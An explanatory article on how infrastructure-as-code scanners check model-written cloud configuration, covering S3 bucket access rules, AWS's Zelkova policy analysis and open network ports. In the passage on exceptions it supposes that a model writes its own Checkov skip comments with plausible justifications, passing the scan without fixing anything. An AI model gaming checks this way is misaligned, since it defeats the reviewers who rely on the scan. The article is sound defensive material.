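# Policy-as-code scanning of cloud configuration written by AI models

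## Infrastructure as code and how a misconfiguration scanner works

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing computing infrastructure (servers, storage, networks and the permissions between them) in text files, which a program uses to create that infrastructure. It replaced much of the manual work in cloud providers' web consoles and let teams manage infrastructure as they do software, by keeping the files under version control, reviewing changes and reusing what others have written. It also made mistakes easy to copy, and one wrong line can expose a company's files to the whole internet. Engineers call such a line a misconfiguration because the software works as designed but someone has set it up incorrectly.

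Language models now write much of this configuration text. Before deploying it, a team can run it through a scanner, a program that checks the files against a library of fixed security rules and reports each violation. Policy as code means writing such rules as programs instead of as a manual. A scanner is attractive for checking files written by a language model because it gives the same result each time it runs on a given file. The usefulness of that result depends on what the scanner can read from the file.

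### From a text file to a running resource

Terraform, which the company HashiCorp released in 2014, is the most widely used infrastructure-as-code tool. The following Terraform file declares one storage bucket, a named container for files, on Amazon's cloud, AWS:

```
variable "acl" {
  default = "public-read"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-reports"
  acl    = var.acl
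}
```

The first block declares a variable and gives it a default value. The second declares a resource of the type `aws_s3_bucket`, and takes the bucket's access control list, or ACL, from that variable. The value `public-read` grants everyone permission to read the bucket. (Newer Terraform code usually puts the ACL in a resource block of its own. The older form keeps the example short.)

Turning this text into a real bucket takes four steps, none of which checks whether the reports should be public. First, someone writes the file. Next, `terraform validate` checks its syntax and the names and types of its arguments, and the file passes because `public-read` is a legal value. Then `terraform plan` contacts the cloud provider, compares the declared resources with the existing ones and lists the changes, in this case one bucket to create. Finally, `terraform apply` creates the bucket by calling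 the provider's API.

A CloudFormation template does the same job in Amazon's format, but only for Amazon's cloud. A Kubernetes manifest declares what should run on a Kubernetes cluster, which is a group of machines that run applications in containers. Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster until it matches the manifest.

### The main scanners

Checkov, Trivy and KICS are the main general-purpose scanners still in active use. *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark of model-written configuration, runs all three. Many other scanners handle only Kubernetes. The rule counts below come from *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) and cover only Kubernetes rules. Most of these tools have many more rules for Terraform.

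| Scanner | Maintainer | Kubernetes rules | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkov | Palo Alto Networks | 110+ | active |
| Trivy | Aqua Security | 160+ | active, successor to tfsec |
| KICS | Checkmarx | 140+ | active |
| tfsec | Aqua Security | not in the comparison | still runs, no new rules |
| Terrascan | Tenable | 30+ | archived |

Aqua announced in February 2023 that it would fold tfsec into Trivy. Since then, tfsec has received only dependency updates, the latest in May 2025, according to the comparison site AppSec Santa. Tenable archived Terrascan on 20 November 2025, according to env0, a vendor of infrastructure tooling. Both scanners still run in older pipelines and appear in older studies. Retired scanners can still return "passed", but nobody adds rules for cloud services launched since their retirement.

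The active tools have had security problems. In March 2026 attackers put credential-stealing malware into official releases of Trivy, and Microsoft (2026) reported that the campaign then spread to KICS. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0303* (2026) describes a flaw in Checkov versions before 3.2.532 that could run an attacker's code when a user scanned a folder containing the attacker's configuration file. These incidents concern the safety of running a scanner, not the accuracy of its verdicts.

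### A scan, step by step

A scanner first parses the file into a tree of blocks and arguments, so that `acl` becomes a property of one bucket. If a syntax error stops the parser, the rules have nothing to run on, and the scanner can produce the same empty report as it would for a flawless file. *Compared to What?* counts resources with a separate parse because scanner output "degrades silently when a file cannot be parsed".

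Next the scanner fills in variables. According to Checkov's *Handling Variables*, Checkov collects the default values in the files and puts each one wherever an expression refers to it, so `var.acl` in the example becomes `public-read`. A team that overrides its defaults in a separate variables file has to give the scanner that file too. Expressions are harder to handle than plain values because the scanner has to compute them as Terraform would. The scanner from the security company Snyk, for instance, supports most of Terraform's text functions but not `lower`, `replace` or `regex`.

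Modules also make scanning harder. A module is a reusable package of Terraform code, which a file calls by naming its source and passing in a few values. In an example from Checkov's documentation, a few lines call a module that sets up a whole cluster on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The cluster's settings are in the module, which may be on another server, and a regular Checkov scan of the folder does not reach them. To scan them, the user has to add a flag that makes Checkov download external modules, and supply an access token if the module is private. Checkov can also reuse copies that Terraform has already downloaded, but according to the documentation of Prisma Cloud, Palo Alto Networks' commercial platform, it then does not support modules nested inside other modules. Trivy downloads remote modules by default, with no command-line option to prevent this, so it may scan cluster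 settings that a regular Checkov scan misses.

Once the values are in place, the scanner links resources that refer to one another into a graph. Checkov gained this ability with version 2.0. InfoQ's *Infrastructure Vulnerability Scanner Checkov Adds Context Aware Assessments* (2021) explains the reason with the example of a MySQL database whose own block does not show whether outsiders can reach it. That depends on the security group, a set of firewall rules, that the block refers to. Earlier versions could flag an open security group but could not link it to the database that used it.

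Then the rules run. The simplest kind tests one attribute of one resource. Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_20, reduced to pseudo-code, is short:

```
for each resource of type aws_s3_bucket:
    if acl is "public-read", "public-read-write" or "website":
        FAILED
    otherwise:
        PASSED
```

The example bucket fails, but it passes if the author changes the variable's default to `private`. A bucket with no `acl` line also passes, which is reasonable because Amazon makes new buckets private by default.

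Other rules check how resources are related, so they need the graph. Checkov's CKV2_AWS_2 fails a disk volume only if it is attached to a server and its `encrypted` attribute isn't true. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Embrace Kubernetes Security With Checkov's Graph Connections* describes a Kubernetes rule, CKV2_K8S_6, that flags any pod (the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs) without a network policy attached. A rule that checks for something missing relies on the scanner having all the files. If another team keeps the network policies in its own repository, every pod fails.

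Finally, the scanner reports its findings. For the bucket, Checkov prints the rule's number and title, the result, the name of the resource and its lines in the file. A user who disagrees with a finding can silence it with a comment in the code, and tfsec lets the comment include an expiry date for the exception.

### Source files, plans and unknown values

A scanner can read a Terraform plan as well as the source files. The user runs `terraform plan`, converts the result to JSON, and scans that. The main advantage is that a plan can include values missing from the source files. If the variable in the example had no default, Terraform would still need a value before it could apply the configuration, as HashiCorp's tutorial explains. An operator might type `public-read` on the command line, and that value would appear in the plan but not in the source files. Konstantin Security's *Terraform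 plan analysis with Checkov and Bridgecrew*, a repost of an article by Checkov's makers, rates the context available in a plan as medium, at the apply stage as high, and in the running system as very high.

When a file creates resources in a loop, the plan does not fully record which resource refers to which. In an example from Trivy's documentation, a loop creates both a bucket and its separate ACL, and a rule that checks the relation between them may have no link to follow. Checkov offers a "deep analysis" option that restores such links by merging the plan's graph with the graph of the source files. It also skips four rules on plans because they test settings that a plan leaves out. Its documentation advises scanning plans only in a secure pipeline, since they may contain passwords. Making a plan also usually requires credentials for the cloud account. A source scan needs only the text,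 so it is more convenient for checking a file that a model has just written.

The provider assigns identifiers, network addresses and domain names only when it creates a resource, so a scan before deployment cannot read them. Terraform's own checks have the same limit. HashiCorp describes one that returns "known after apply" until the load balancer it depends on is ready. Source scans also lack the results of data blocks, which look up things that already exist in the cloud account. Terraform queries the provider for these results during planning, but Trivy does not.

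The tools differ in how they treat a value they cannot resolve. According to Trivy's *Terraform* documentation, an expression that depends on such a value may evaluate to unknown or fall back to a default, which can cause a false positive (a finding where nothing is wrong) or a missed fault. The security tool Mondoo leaves the reference as text, so part of a bucket's name, for example, reaches a rule as the string `random_string.random.id`. Checkov's guide to variables explains how defaults are used but gives no procedure for a variable without one.

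Whether an unresolved reference produces a false pass or a false failure depends largely on how the rule is written. The bucket rule lists forbidden values and passes everything else, so it would pass an unresolved reference and could miss a public bucket. The volume rule requires `encrypted` to equal true, so it would fail an unresolved reference even if the volume is encrypted. Unless the scanner's report marks the value as unknown, a reader cannot tell such a verdict from one based on a real value.

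### Determinism, precision and recall

These scanners are deterministic, so the same files, tool version and settings always give the same result. The files include any remote modules, so a new release of a module changes the input even if nobody has edited the local folder. Determinism is an advantage over asking a language model to review the configuration, since the model may give different answers about the same file. A team can agree on a rule once and then apply it to every deployment.

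Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, and the clearest evidence is that deterministic tools contradict each other. *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2025) compared Checkov and tfsec on rules that both tools had. In 326 of 3,026 shared checks, one tool reported a pass and the other a failure. In one project, the first of three network listeners used encrypted HTTPS, the second used an expression to choose between HTTPS and plain HTTP, and the third used plain HTTP. Checkov correctly reported a failure and tfsec reported a pass, and each would repeat its result on every run. A manual review of 97 disputed cases put Checkov's accuracy at 81% and tfsec's at 18%. Those percentages apply only to disputed cases. The study did not check the cases where the tools agreed, and both may have been wrong there.

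Two measures keep the kinds of error apart. Precision is the share of findings that point to real faults. Recall, or coverage, is the share of real faults that the scanner reports. Take a configuration with 20 real faults, on which a scanner produces 25 findings. Fifteen of these match real faults and ten are false positives:

precision = 15 / 25 = 60%

recall = 15 / 20 = 75%

Five faults go unreported. Determinism guarantees that the same five will go unreported next time.

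Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Researchers can calculate precision by checking each of the 25 findings. To calculate recall, they must also know the total number of faults, here 20, which the scanner doesn't report. They therefore have to search for faults by hand or plant them, as Krieger and colleagues did to test ten Kubernetes scanners.

### Three conditions for near-complete coverage

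A scanner can catch nearly every fault that is visible in the text it scans, has a rule written for it, and is a fault regardless of the owner's intent. Intent here means what the owner wants the system to do and whom it should serve.

As described above, a scanner cannot fully check settings that depend on unresolved variables, modules on other servers or firewall rules in another team's repository. It also cannot check anything that Terraform files do not contain. Verdet and colleagues give the example of an industry recommendation that companies with several cloud accounts manage their users centrally, which depends on how they set up the accounts. Findings can also overstate a risk. For example, a missing encryption setting on a bucket matters less if someone encrypts the files before uploading them.

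Each tool has its own set of rules. Rules often start as written guidance, such as the hardening guidelines from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and a tool's developers then translate some of it into code. When Verdet and colleagues matched such guidance for the three largest clouds to the tools' built-in rules, they selected 287 rules in Checkov and 180 in tfsec, of which only 121 overlapped. A fault that is obvious in the text can therefore go unreported because the team chose the other scanner. The disputed verdicts suggest that a rule can also exist but be badly written.

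Better parsing and more rules do not show what the owner of a configuration intended. In the example, `public-read` is correct if the bucket holds pictures for a public website but causes a serious leak if it holds salary reports, and the two files could be identical. A live password in a source file, by contrast, is a fault whatever the owner intended. Owners can record some of their intent in the file. env0 shows a custom Terrascan rule that fails a public bucket only if it has the tag `Scope = PCI`, a reference to the security standard for payment-card data. Such a rule works only if somebody has tagged the right buckets.

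### Faulty configuration before language models

People wrote configuration that failed these rules well before models did. Verdet and colleagues scanned 812 open-source projects with Terraform files, 401 for AWS, 137 for Microsoft's Azure and 274 for Google Cloud, after removing tutorials, course work and deliberately insecure examples. They collected the AWS projects in September and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and the rest by April 2023, so people must have written nearly all of the code. The median AWS project passed 71% of its Checkov checks, the median Google Cloud project 57% and the median Azure project 50%.

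Failures were concentrated in certain categories. Authors seldom granted blanket administrator rights, and 98.8% of Checkov's checks for this passed in the Google Cloud projects. On AWS, encryption of stored data and logging were among the weakest categories. Provider defaults explain part of this pattern. Google encrypts most stored data by default, so data that fails an encryption check there is often still encrypted. A failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Public repositories also include hobby projects whose authors may have cared little about security. Even so, the human pass rates are low enough that a fault rate for model-written files means little without a human rate from the same scanners. *Compared to What?* builds its benchmark around that comparison.

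## Public storage buckets

One line of configuration can let anyone on the internet read a storage bucket, and a scanner rule against that line is short. But on S3, Amazon's storage service, that line is one of several settings that control access, and some of the others are outside the file. Amazon also changed the defaults in 2023, which left some scanner rules out of date.

### What makes a bucket public

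An owner can make a bucket public in two main ways. The older way is an ACL, like the one in the Terraform example above. *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, in AWS's S3 user guide, defines an ACL as public if it grants any permission to one of two built-in groups, `AllUsers` (everyone) or `AuthenticatedUsers` (everyone signed in to any AWS account). According to AWS, a public ACL on a bucket can let strangers list the files, or upload and delete them, depending on the permission, but it does not by itself let everyone download the files, which have their own ACLs.

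The other way is a bucket policy, a JSON document that states who may perform which actions on the bucket and under what conditions.

Block Public Access, which AWS introduced in 2018, overrides both. It has four settings:

| Setting | Effect when on |
|---|---|
| BlockPublicAcls | AWS rejects requests that set a public ACL, but existing ACLs stay in force |
| IgnorePublicAcls | AWS ignores public ACLs, old and new |
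| BlockPublicPolicy | AWS rejects a new bucket policy that allows public access |
| RestrictPublicBuckets | If a bucket has a public policy, only AWS services and authorized users in the owner's account can use it |

An owner can turn on these four settings for one bucket or a whole account, and a company with many accounts can turn on all four settings across those accounts. If the settings differ between levels, S3 applies the most restrictive combination.

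New buckets have always been private until someone opened them, but a 2023 change made them harder to open. AWS announced the change on 13 December 2022, began deploying it on 5 April 2023 and had applied it in every Region (a geographic group of data centres) by 28 April (AWS, 2023). Since then, every new bucket starts with all four Block Public Access settings on and with ACLs disabled. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that the web console already used these defaults. The change extended them to buckets created through the command line, CloudFormation or the API, which Terraform uses.

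The `public-read` line therefore no longer opens a new bucket by itself. Flagging it is still valid, because the author asked for a public bucket, but AWS will refuse the request. To make a new bucket public, someone must first turn off part of the block. Until then, attaching a public policy fails with an "access denied" error.

### Three checks on one bucket

The following bucket holds reports for everyone in one company. AWS calls a group of accounts under common management an organization, and `o-12345678` is the ID of the company's organization.

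```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect    = "Allow"
      Principal = "*"
      Action    = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource  = "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
      Condition = {
        StringEquals = { "aws:PrincipalOrgID" = "o-12345678" }
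      }
    }]
  })
}
```

The bucket passes the simplest check, Checkov's ACL rule CKV_AWS_20, because it has no ACL. Another Checkov rule, CKV_AWS_70, ensures, according to its title, that a bucket "does not allow an action with any Principal". A principal is the identity that makes a request, and the asterisk stands for all principals. A rule that looked only for the asterisk would fail this bucket, even though the condition limits access to one company.

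A more elaborate check uses the scanner's graph to look for a public-access block that refers to the bucket. Palo Alto Networks' *S3 Bucket does not have public access blocks misconfiguration detected in code* describes such a rule, whose number matches Checkov's CKV2_AWS_6. The example file has no block, so the bucket fails. The documentation justifies the rule by saying that a block "defaults to False" if nobody attaches one, but that stopped being true for new buckets in April 2023. If Terraform creates the example bucket today, it starts with all four protections on, so the scanner flags a bucket that is private by default.

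The rule still has some use because Terraform can manage buckets that predate the change and never had a block, and the file doesn't show a bucket's age. Writing the block into the file also lets Terraform restore it if someone removes it by hand. But a model usually writes files for new infrastructure, where a missing block is little evidence of exposure, so counting these findings as open buckets greatly overestimates how many are open.

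Scanner makers disagree about what a missing public access block means. Snyk calls the AWS default secure. For one related finding, it recommends setting `block_public_policy` to true or removing the setting entirely, which suggests that an absent setting passes and an explicit `false` fails. That is closer to how AWS now behaves. The older rule in Aqua Security's *S3 Access block should block public ACL* fails a different file, one that links a block to the bucket but writes no settings in it. This file is faulty because Terraform treats the omitted settings as false, which switches off protections the bucket would have had without the block. A rule that checked only for the presence of a block would pass the file.

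Datadog's rule *s3 bucket public acl overridden by public access block* flags buckets that have a public ACL but are private because a public access block overrides it. Datadog rates this as high severity because the ACL could mislead developers. That may be a fair criticism of the code, but outsiders can't use the ACL to access the bucket while the block is on.

The third kind of check determines what the bucket policy allows. AWS (2024) added one to its IAM Access Analyzer in June 2024, for use before deployment. According to AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess*, the caller submits a policy and its resource type, and the service returns PASS or FAIL. For a failure, it also identifies the statement responsible. Developers can run the check from VS Code on CloudFormation templates and Terraform plans, or automatically on GitHub with *terraform aws iam policy validator*, which extracts the policies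 from Terraform code. AWS charges for each check.

The three checks give these results when the policy changes and the rest of the file stays the same:

| Policy on the bucket | ACL rule | Linked-block rule | Policy analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | fail | nothing to analyse |
| Anyone in organization `o-12345678` | pass | fail | not public |
| Any user named Alice in a finance department | pass | fail | public |

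The ACL rule and the linked-block rule give the same results on every row, so they cannot help a reviewer find the one policy that would allow public access. If the author adds a complete block to the file, all three rows pass both rules. AWS then rejects the Alice policy when Terraform tries to attach it.

### How Zelkova analyses a policy

The policy analysis runs on Zelkova, a tool that AWS built to reason about access policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Each request to AWS has a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which includes details such as the request's source network address. A policy consists of statements that allow or deny certain requests. AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does.

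Zelkova turns this into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants:

granted = (allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

One example in the paper concerns a university bucket called `cs240`, which holds an exam and its answers. The policy lets everyone read everything in the bucket, then denies students the answers. In slightly simplified form, it becomes:

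```
Y0:  action = getObject  and  resource matches cs240/*
Y1:  action = getObject  and  principal = students
     and  resource = cs240/Answer.pdf
Y:   Y0 and not Y1
```

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for values that make a formula true. The theories cover data such as text, numbers and network addresses. If the principal is a stranger, the action is `getObject` and the resource is `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, then Y0 is true and Y1 is false, so Y is true. The policy grants the request, which makes the bucket public. The stranger could also read the exam answers, because the policy denies them only to students.

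AWS gives a smaller example of the same mistake. To keep one principal out of a bucket, an author writes a statement that allows everyone except that principal. The formula contains "principal ≠ 11112222333", which is true of almost everyone in the world.

The method also avoids flagging policies that only look dangerous. In an example from AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, one statement allows everyone to read a bucket and another denies everyone outside organization `o-12345678`. The denial always applies to outsiders, so none of their requests can satisfy the formula. A rule that read each statement separately would wrongly report the bucket as public. Backes and colleagues call such pattern checks unsound because they do not fully account for how the policy language works.

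A single operator can change who has access. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both meant to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. One uses the operator `ArnEquals` and works as intended. The other uses `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, which requires the source to be `mytopic` only if the request names a source. A request that names no source meets that condition, so anyone can write to the queue. A reviewer who doesn't know the operator would probably miss this, and a language model could easily copy the wrong form from existing code.

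When the solver finds no request that satisfies the formula, it has ruled out every possible request, which testing individual requests can't do. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to define a property called Trust Safety, which a policy has if no untrusted principal can get access. The method first reduces each policy to the part that could grant untrusted access. In most cases that is enough to show whether the policy is Trust Safe without running the solver. S3 uses the method to analyse millions of policies a day.

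Analyzing access policies is hard in theory, but only a few policies are hard to analyze in practice. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time or encounters something it does not support, Zelkova returns "unknown". According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the checks that AWS offers to developers fail a policy when they cannot fully determine what it grants. False positives are therefore more likely than misses in these cases.

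The developers' check examines only the policy it receives. It ignores ACLs, so a bucket whose policy gets a PASS can still be public. It also ignores the public-access block, so it may give a FAIL to a policy that AWS would reject anyway.

### AWS's definition of "public"

To search for an untrusted request, AWS needs a definition of trust, which the owner has not given. AWS infers one from the policy, because asking the owner would have complicated a feature that it wanted owners to turn on with one click.

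According to the S3 user guide, a policy counts as public unless it grants access only to fixed values, meaning values without wildcards, of certain properties, such as a named principal, an account, an organization or a private network. For example, a condition that limits access to the private network `vpc-91237329` makes a policy non-public, but the pattern `vpc-*` does not, because it matches anybody's network.

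*Understanding S3 Block Public Access* uses first names to explain what counts as public access. An owner can reasonably trust account 111122223333, because someone controls it. Trusting everyone named Andrew amounts to public access, since nobody controls the name. Trusting every Andrew within one account is fine because the account limits who that includes.

Whether a policy is public therefore depends less on how many conditions it has than on who controls them. The blog post's version of the Alice policy has six conditions: the caller must be a user named Alice, have a tag for the finance department, belong to any AWS organization, use two-factor authentication, connect securely and come from the address 10.20.30.40 within a private network. A stranger can meet all six by creating a user named Alice in their own account and setting up a network with that address, so the policy is public.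 The policy for the company's reports has one condition and could admit hundreds of thousands of users, but it is not public, because outsiders cannot add themselves to the organization.

A bucket can pass a check for public access and still be shared with the wrong people. It would pass if salary reports in it were open to the whole company, or if a file were shared with the wrong outside account. The check also assumes that the owner chose the accounts named in the policy. If a model copied an account number from an example in its training data, the check treats that account the same as one the owner supplied.

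### How many addresses count as the public

Network addresses fit this scheme badly. A company may reasonably limit a bucket to its own addresses, and a large company may own millions. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* that a policy could also list hundreds of such ranges and in effect admit the entire internet. Each range might look reasonable on its own. A policy becomes public somewhere between admitting one company and admitting the whole internet, but logic alone does not determine where.

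After setting aside access limited to other trusted entities, the AWS check treats a policy as public if it allows more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) IPv4 addresses. AWS chose this threshold after talking to customers. It is the size of a "/8" block, in which the first 8 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, and D'Antoni and colleagues describe it as the largest block that a single entity owns.

Their worked example has four statements:

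- Anyone in account 444455556666 may connect from a certain range.
- A user named Alice may connect from 14.0.0.0/7, which covers all addresses beginning with 14 or 15.
- A user named Bob may connect from 20.0.0.0/7, which covers all addresses beginning with 20 or 21.
- Nobody may connect from an address beginning with 14.

The check drops the statement about the account, because AWS assigns account numbers and the owner can trust one. It keeps those about Alice and Bob, because anyone can create a user with either name. It then sorts the remaining addresses into groups that the policy treats alike and asks the solver about one address from each:

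addresses beginning with 14: denied, 0

addresses beginning with 15: allowed, 2²⁴

addresses beginning with 20 or 21: allowed, 2²⁵

total = 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ = 50,331,648

The total exceeds 16,777,216, so the policy is public. Grouping the addresses means the solver does not have to check each one, which would take longer than the time available. D'Antoni and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 700,000 policies with a three-second limit for each, and the better version timed out on seven. Because of that limit, the result for a very difficult policy could in principle depend on how busy the computer is, so such checks are not quite deterministic.

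The threshold is a sensible convention, but it can misjudge a policy in both directions. Adding one address to a policy that admits 16,777,216 changes its classification from not public to public. A policy that admits only a small range can still let strangers in if the range belongs to a hosting company that rents addresses to anyone who pays. This is the most thoroughly formalized check in the field, yet people still had to define "public" before a solver could apply it.

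### Blocking public access for a whole account

A company that doesn't need public buckets can avoid most of these difficulties by turning on all four settings for its account. They cover every current and future bucket in the account and, according to the S3 user guide, are "enforced regardless of how the resources are created", whether with Terraform, a script or the web console. They also override public settings on individual files, according to AWS's *Configuring block public access settings for your account*.

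The block acts when AWS receives the request, so it catches public settings even when they come from unresolved variables or remote modules. For this fault, it can largely replace detection. If a model writes a public policy and the scanner misses it, AWS rejects the policy, and the team can see from the error that something in the file needs attention.

Setting the block on each bucket separately is weaker than setting it for the whole account. According to the user guide, a bucket policy can give users permission to change the bucket's own block, so anyone who can edit the policy could add that permission and then remove the block. With the account-wide setting on, AWS still rejects public policies even if someone changes the bucket's setting. AWS has since extended the feature to organizations, where administrators can apply it to many accounts and audit it with AWS's CloudTrail logs.

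One drawback of the block is that it can unexpectedly cut off a partner with whom the owner shares data. In an example from the user guide, a bucket policy grants access to an AWS logging service, a second company account and the public. With RestrictPublicBuckets on, the logging service keeps its access, but the second account loses its own, even though its grant was specific. This happens because the public statement makes the whole policy public, and S3 then cuts off other accounts. Removing the public statement restores the second account's access.

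The block overrides public policies and ACLs without deleting them, so a bucket with a forgotten public grant becomes public again as soon as someone lifts the block. A scan of the source files can find such grants before that happens. The block also does not cover every route to the data. AWS advises owners to separately inspect the policies attached to users, roles, and related resources such as encryption keys.

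Someone with enough permission can also turn off the account-wide block, for example with Terraform's `aws_s3_account_public_access_block` resource. A model could write this resource with its settings at `false`, which would be much more serious than leaving out the block on one bucket because it affects the entire account. The simplest protection is to run Terraform under an identity that lacks the `s3:PutAccountPublicAccessBlock` permission.

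### Buckets that should be public

Some buckets exist to be read by strangers. They hold the pages of a website, for instance, or a dataset that a research group wants others to download. To publish such a bucket today, the author needs a policy that lets everyone read the files and a block with two of its protections off:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "site" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.site.id
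  block_public_acls       = true
  ignore_public_acls      = true
  block_public_policy     = false
  restrict_public_buckets = false
}
```

These lines make public buckets easier for a scanner to detect than they were before 2023. A new bucket rarely becomes public through an omission, and the lines that open it are usually in the configuration. Checkov has a rule for each of the four settings, so this block would fail CKV_AWS_54 and CKV_AWS_56 regardless of what the bucket holds.

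An account-wide block on public access prevents any bucket in the account from being public, because the most restrictive setting applies. To have a public bucket, the owner has to relax the account's settings or keep public buckets in a separate account. The separate account seems better where a company can manage one, because everything in it is public on purpose and the other accounts need no exceptions.

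A team can record exceptions in the configuration file itself. Checkov skips a rule for one resource if the author adds a comment with the rule's number and, optionally, a reason. Its documentation uses the example of a public bucket, with the reason "The bucket is a public static content host". Checkov's output then marks the rule as SKIPPED and prints the reason. A command-line option can also omit a rule from an entire run, but the rule then doesn't appear in the output. The comment is therefore better for an exception that someone may have to justify later.

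Owners can also record an exception outside the file. IAM Access Analyzer reports buckets that are already public, and an owner who wants a bucket to stay public can archive the finding to record that intent.

A scanner can't check whether the reason given in a skip comment is true. This matters more when a model writes the file, because the model can produce the public bucket, the skip comment and a plausible justification all at once. *Checkov Terraform vulnerability scanning*, from the software company Sourcegraph, explains that a failed Checkov scan there should in most cases block a proposed change until the author resolves or skips each finding. Under a rule like that, a model that writes its own skip comments can pass the scan without fixing anything, unless a person reviews the comments.

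Whoever approves the change then makes the decision. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Developer suppressions*, a new exception does not affect the platform's periodic scans until someone merges the change that contains it. The finding stays visible for audit, marked as suppressed. *Suppressing Compliance Findings*, from the cloud-management software vendor Kion, describes a stricter arrangement in which only a project's owners can suppress its findings, for a set period or indefinitely, and others have to request it. That suits model-written files well, since a model can draft the request and a named person has to grant it.

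A skip comment suppresses the scanner's warning but does not make the bucket public. Terraform can do that only if the identity it runs under has the permission `s3:PutBucketPublicAccessBlock`, which AWS requires for both adding and removing a bucket's public access block. A team that adds an explicit block to every file, as the linked-block rule requires, must therefore also let its deployment system remove the block. If the team instead relies on the default for new buckets and an account-wide block, it can withhold that permission from the deployment system and give it only to the people who decide what the company publishes.

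## Network ports open to the internet

A scanner can find a firewall rule that allows traffic from the whole internet as easily as it can find a public bucket setting. Whether the rule is a mistake depends on the program behind it, and the configuration file often identifies that program only by a port number.

### One rule on three ports

Each inbound rule in an AWS security group allows traffic from certain addresses to certain ports, and the group blocks everything else. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine a connection is for. By convention, web servers use port 443 for encrypted traffic, the remote-login program SSH uses 22, and the database PostgreSQL uses 5432.

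The range `0.0.0.0/0` means everyone. Unlike a /8 block, a /0 range fixes none of an address's bits, so it covers all 4,294,967,296 IPv4 addresses. The equivalent for IPv6, the newer address format, is `::/0`. This security group opens three ports to everyone:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "app" {
  name = "app"

  ingress {
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
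    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}
```

Port 443 should be open if the machine serves a public website, because visitors can come from any address. Opening port 22 lets anyone on the internet try to log in. A strong key may keep strangers out, but usually only a few administrators need the port, and they could connect from a company address range. An open database port is the hardest to justify, since normally only the company's own application connects to the database.

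Checkov's policy index lists CKV_AWS_24 for port 22 and CKV_AWS_25 for port 3389, which Windows uses for its remote desktop, RDP. The index entries are for CloudFormation, but Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Security Group allows all traffic on SSH port (22)* lists the port 22 rule for Terraform files and plans too. The example fails the first rule and passes the second. Neither rule covers port 5432, so neither flags the open database. Aqua Security's *Security groups should not allow unrestricted ingress to SSH or RDP* describes Trivy's corresponding rule, which covers the same two ports.

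A clean result means only that ports 22 and 3389 are closed to the internet. Other administration ports may still be exposed. For example, some administrators move SSH to port 2222 to avoid programs that guess passwords, and the rule doesn't check that port. A web server on port 443 may also serve an administration page alongside a public site.

A scanning rule can also miss an open address range. Tenable's *Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0* reproduces a control from the Center for Internet Security's benchmark for AWS. Its suggested command searches for the exact text `0.0.0.0/0`, and one suggested fix is to change the source to any other range. Two security group rules for `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1` together admit the same addresses as `0.0.0.0/0`, but the command would find neither. Counting addresses, as AWS does for bucket policies, would catch them.

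### Longer lists of ports

The obvious remedy is to add ports. Datadog's *AWS EC2 instance security groups should not allow unrestricted access to ports* has a longer list that includes the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, the search engine OpenSearch, and several ports that developers use for web applications, such as 5000 and 8080. Tenable has a separate rule for each port, including 80 and 443, the two standard web ports. Datadog's *Unrestricted security group ingress* goes furthest and flags any port that an Ansible file opens to everyone. (Ansible is another infrastructure-as-code tool, used mainly to set up software on machines.)

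Suppose that the website in the example is intentional and the other two open ports are mistakes. Lengthening the list then has these effects:

| Ports in the rule | 443 | 22 | 5432 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 3389 | pass | fail | pass | 100% | 50% |
| 22, 3389 and common database ports | pass | fail | fail | 100% | 100% |
| every port | fail | fail | fail | 67% | 100% |

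The middle row looks ideal only because the database uses its usual port. If someone moves the database to port 15432, that row's rule misses it. The rule for every port would still catch it, but that rule also fails every public website, and each site then needs a recorded exception like those for public buckets. A reviewer who approves dozens of exceptions for web servers may well approve one for a database.

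Severity ratings could help a reviewer sort the findings, but scanner makers disagree about them. Aqua rates an open port 22 as high severity, while Palo Alto Networks rates it as low. Tenable rates an open port 80 as high, and Palo Alto Networks rates it as low (*AWS security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0 to port 80*). Many sites keep port 80 open only to redirect visitors to the encrypted version.

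### From an open rule to a reachable machine

An open rule exposes a resource only if the security group is attached to it, the resource has a public address or a load balancer that forwards traffic to it, and the network has a route to the internet. A program must also be listening on the port. Even then, the program's login may block strangers.

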